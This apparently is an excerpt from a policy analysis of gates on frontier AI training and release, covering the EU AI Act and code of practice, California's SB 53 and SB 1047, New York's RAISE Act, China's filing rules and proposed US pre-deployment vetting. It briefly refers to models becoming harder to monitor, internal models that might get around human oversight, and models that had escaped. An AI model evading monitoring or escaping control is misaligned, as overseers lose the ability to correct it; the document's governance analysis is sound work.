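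Perplexity is therefore easy to forecast but does not measure the danger. Tests of dangerous abilities come closer to measuring it, but their results are hard to forecast, so the two can serve different purposes. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news analysis, notes that a score could show when a model needs extra scrutiny, but reviewers would still need a way to decide whether it passes. A low forecast perplexity could trigger the first check before pre-training, and a fixed amount of spending on reinforcement learning could trigger the later ones.

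OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor the model, but it has not specified the first limit or the evidence a developer would need to pass. According to the same analysis, an agreement would be clearer if it named who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause. Setting the first limit soon would help, because companies will find it easier to agree on one while none of them has a finished model that exceeds it. OpenAI's position is awkward because it released Astra even though the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

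### What the law requires at each stage

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating training. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that a model will reach it. Developers plan their computing well ahead, so they may have to notify the Commission before a run has finished.

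The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how companies can meet the AI Act's requirements. Companies that sign it write a safety framework with criteria for acceptable risk, and agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They run lighter tests at set points during development, then do a fuller assessment and send a report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the European market.

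On paper, this is a training-stage gate. But the developer judges whether the risk is acceptable, and the code is voluntary, though companies that don't sign it still have to comply with the Act. Under powers due to take effect in August 2026, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, so 3% would be about $1 billion. In the example, the developer invests in safety early if a trip costs it more than 400, so a fine of 1,000 would be enough if the developer expected more than a 40% chance of paying it.

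California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has much less to do with training. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The law does not require permission to train or release a model.

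Under SB 53, a developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have narrowed its security requirement just before releasing Claude Opus 4 even if the law had been in force. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the $400 million that would change the developer's decision in the example. The law probably works mainly by letting outsiders compare a company's conduct with its public promises.

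SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later training. If Sam McCandlish is right that most Claude models released in 2026 used less, the law's release requirements would not cover them unless the state changes the definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the Californian and European rules, covers models it has released to outside users. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the concern is that they might get around human oversight.

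The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The revised law is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

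| Rule | Before and during training | At release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Notify the Commission, test at set points, continue only if the developer judges the risk acceptable | Full risk assessment and a report to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report on risks from internal use | Publish a summary of the risk assessment |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Publish a safety framework | Disclosure similar to California's |

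California had considered a true pre-training requirement. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely before they began training. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a rule aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. His objection has held up as a criticism of computing thresholds, but it is a weaker argument against the precautions themselves, which OpenAI and Anthropic partly adopted after their models had escaped.

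The American federal government held back Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 in 2026 only after their developers had paid to train them. Condon reports that after OpenAI's second halt, President Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although he had agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI. A developer planning a training run at that point could hardly have predicted what would make the government step in.

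### Proposals for mandatory vetting before release

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI model unless they took part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. Fines would start at $1 million a day. The model in the running example would earn about $4.1 million a day if its $1,500 million arrived evenly over a year, so a developer fined only the minimum would still be better off releasing the model and paying.

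In its October policy paper, OpenAI likewise called for stronger public institutions that could evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. The paper leaves open whether a bad result would block a release. An evaluator without the power to block a release could embarrass a developer but would not change the costs and earnings the developer weighs.

China already requires a form of approval. Since 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessments concentrate on political and illegal content, so they are weak evidence of how a regulator would treat a model with dangerous hacking skills. But they show that a government can routinely make companies submit models before launch.

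An outside evaluator at the release gate did not approve the training run, so it would not be admitting a mistake by refusing release. It can also examine the finished model instead of relying on forecasts. But by then the developer's training costs are sunk, and an evaluator that weighs everyone's gains and losses case by case will release the model in the example. The power to refuse would be most useful if lawmakers fixed the grounds for refusal before training. A developer that expected such a refusal would have its own reasons to run the earlier checks and to stop a training run that was likely to end in refusal.
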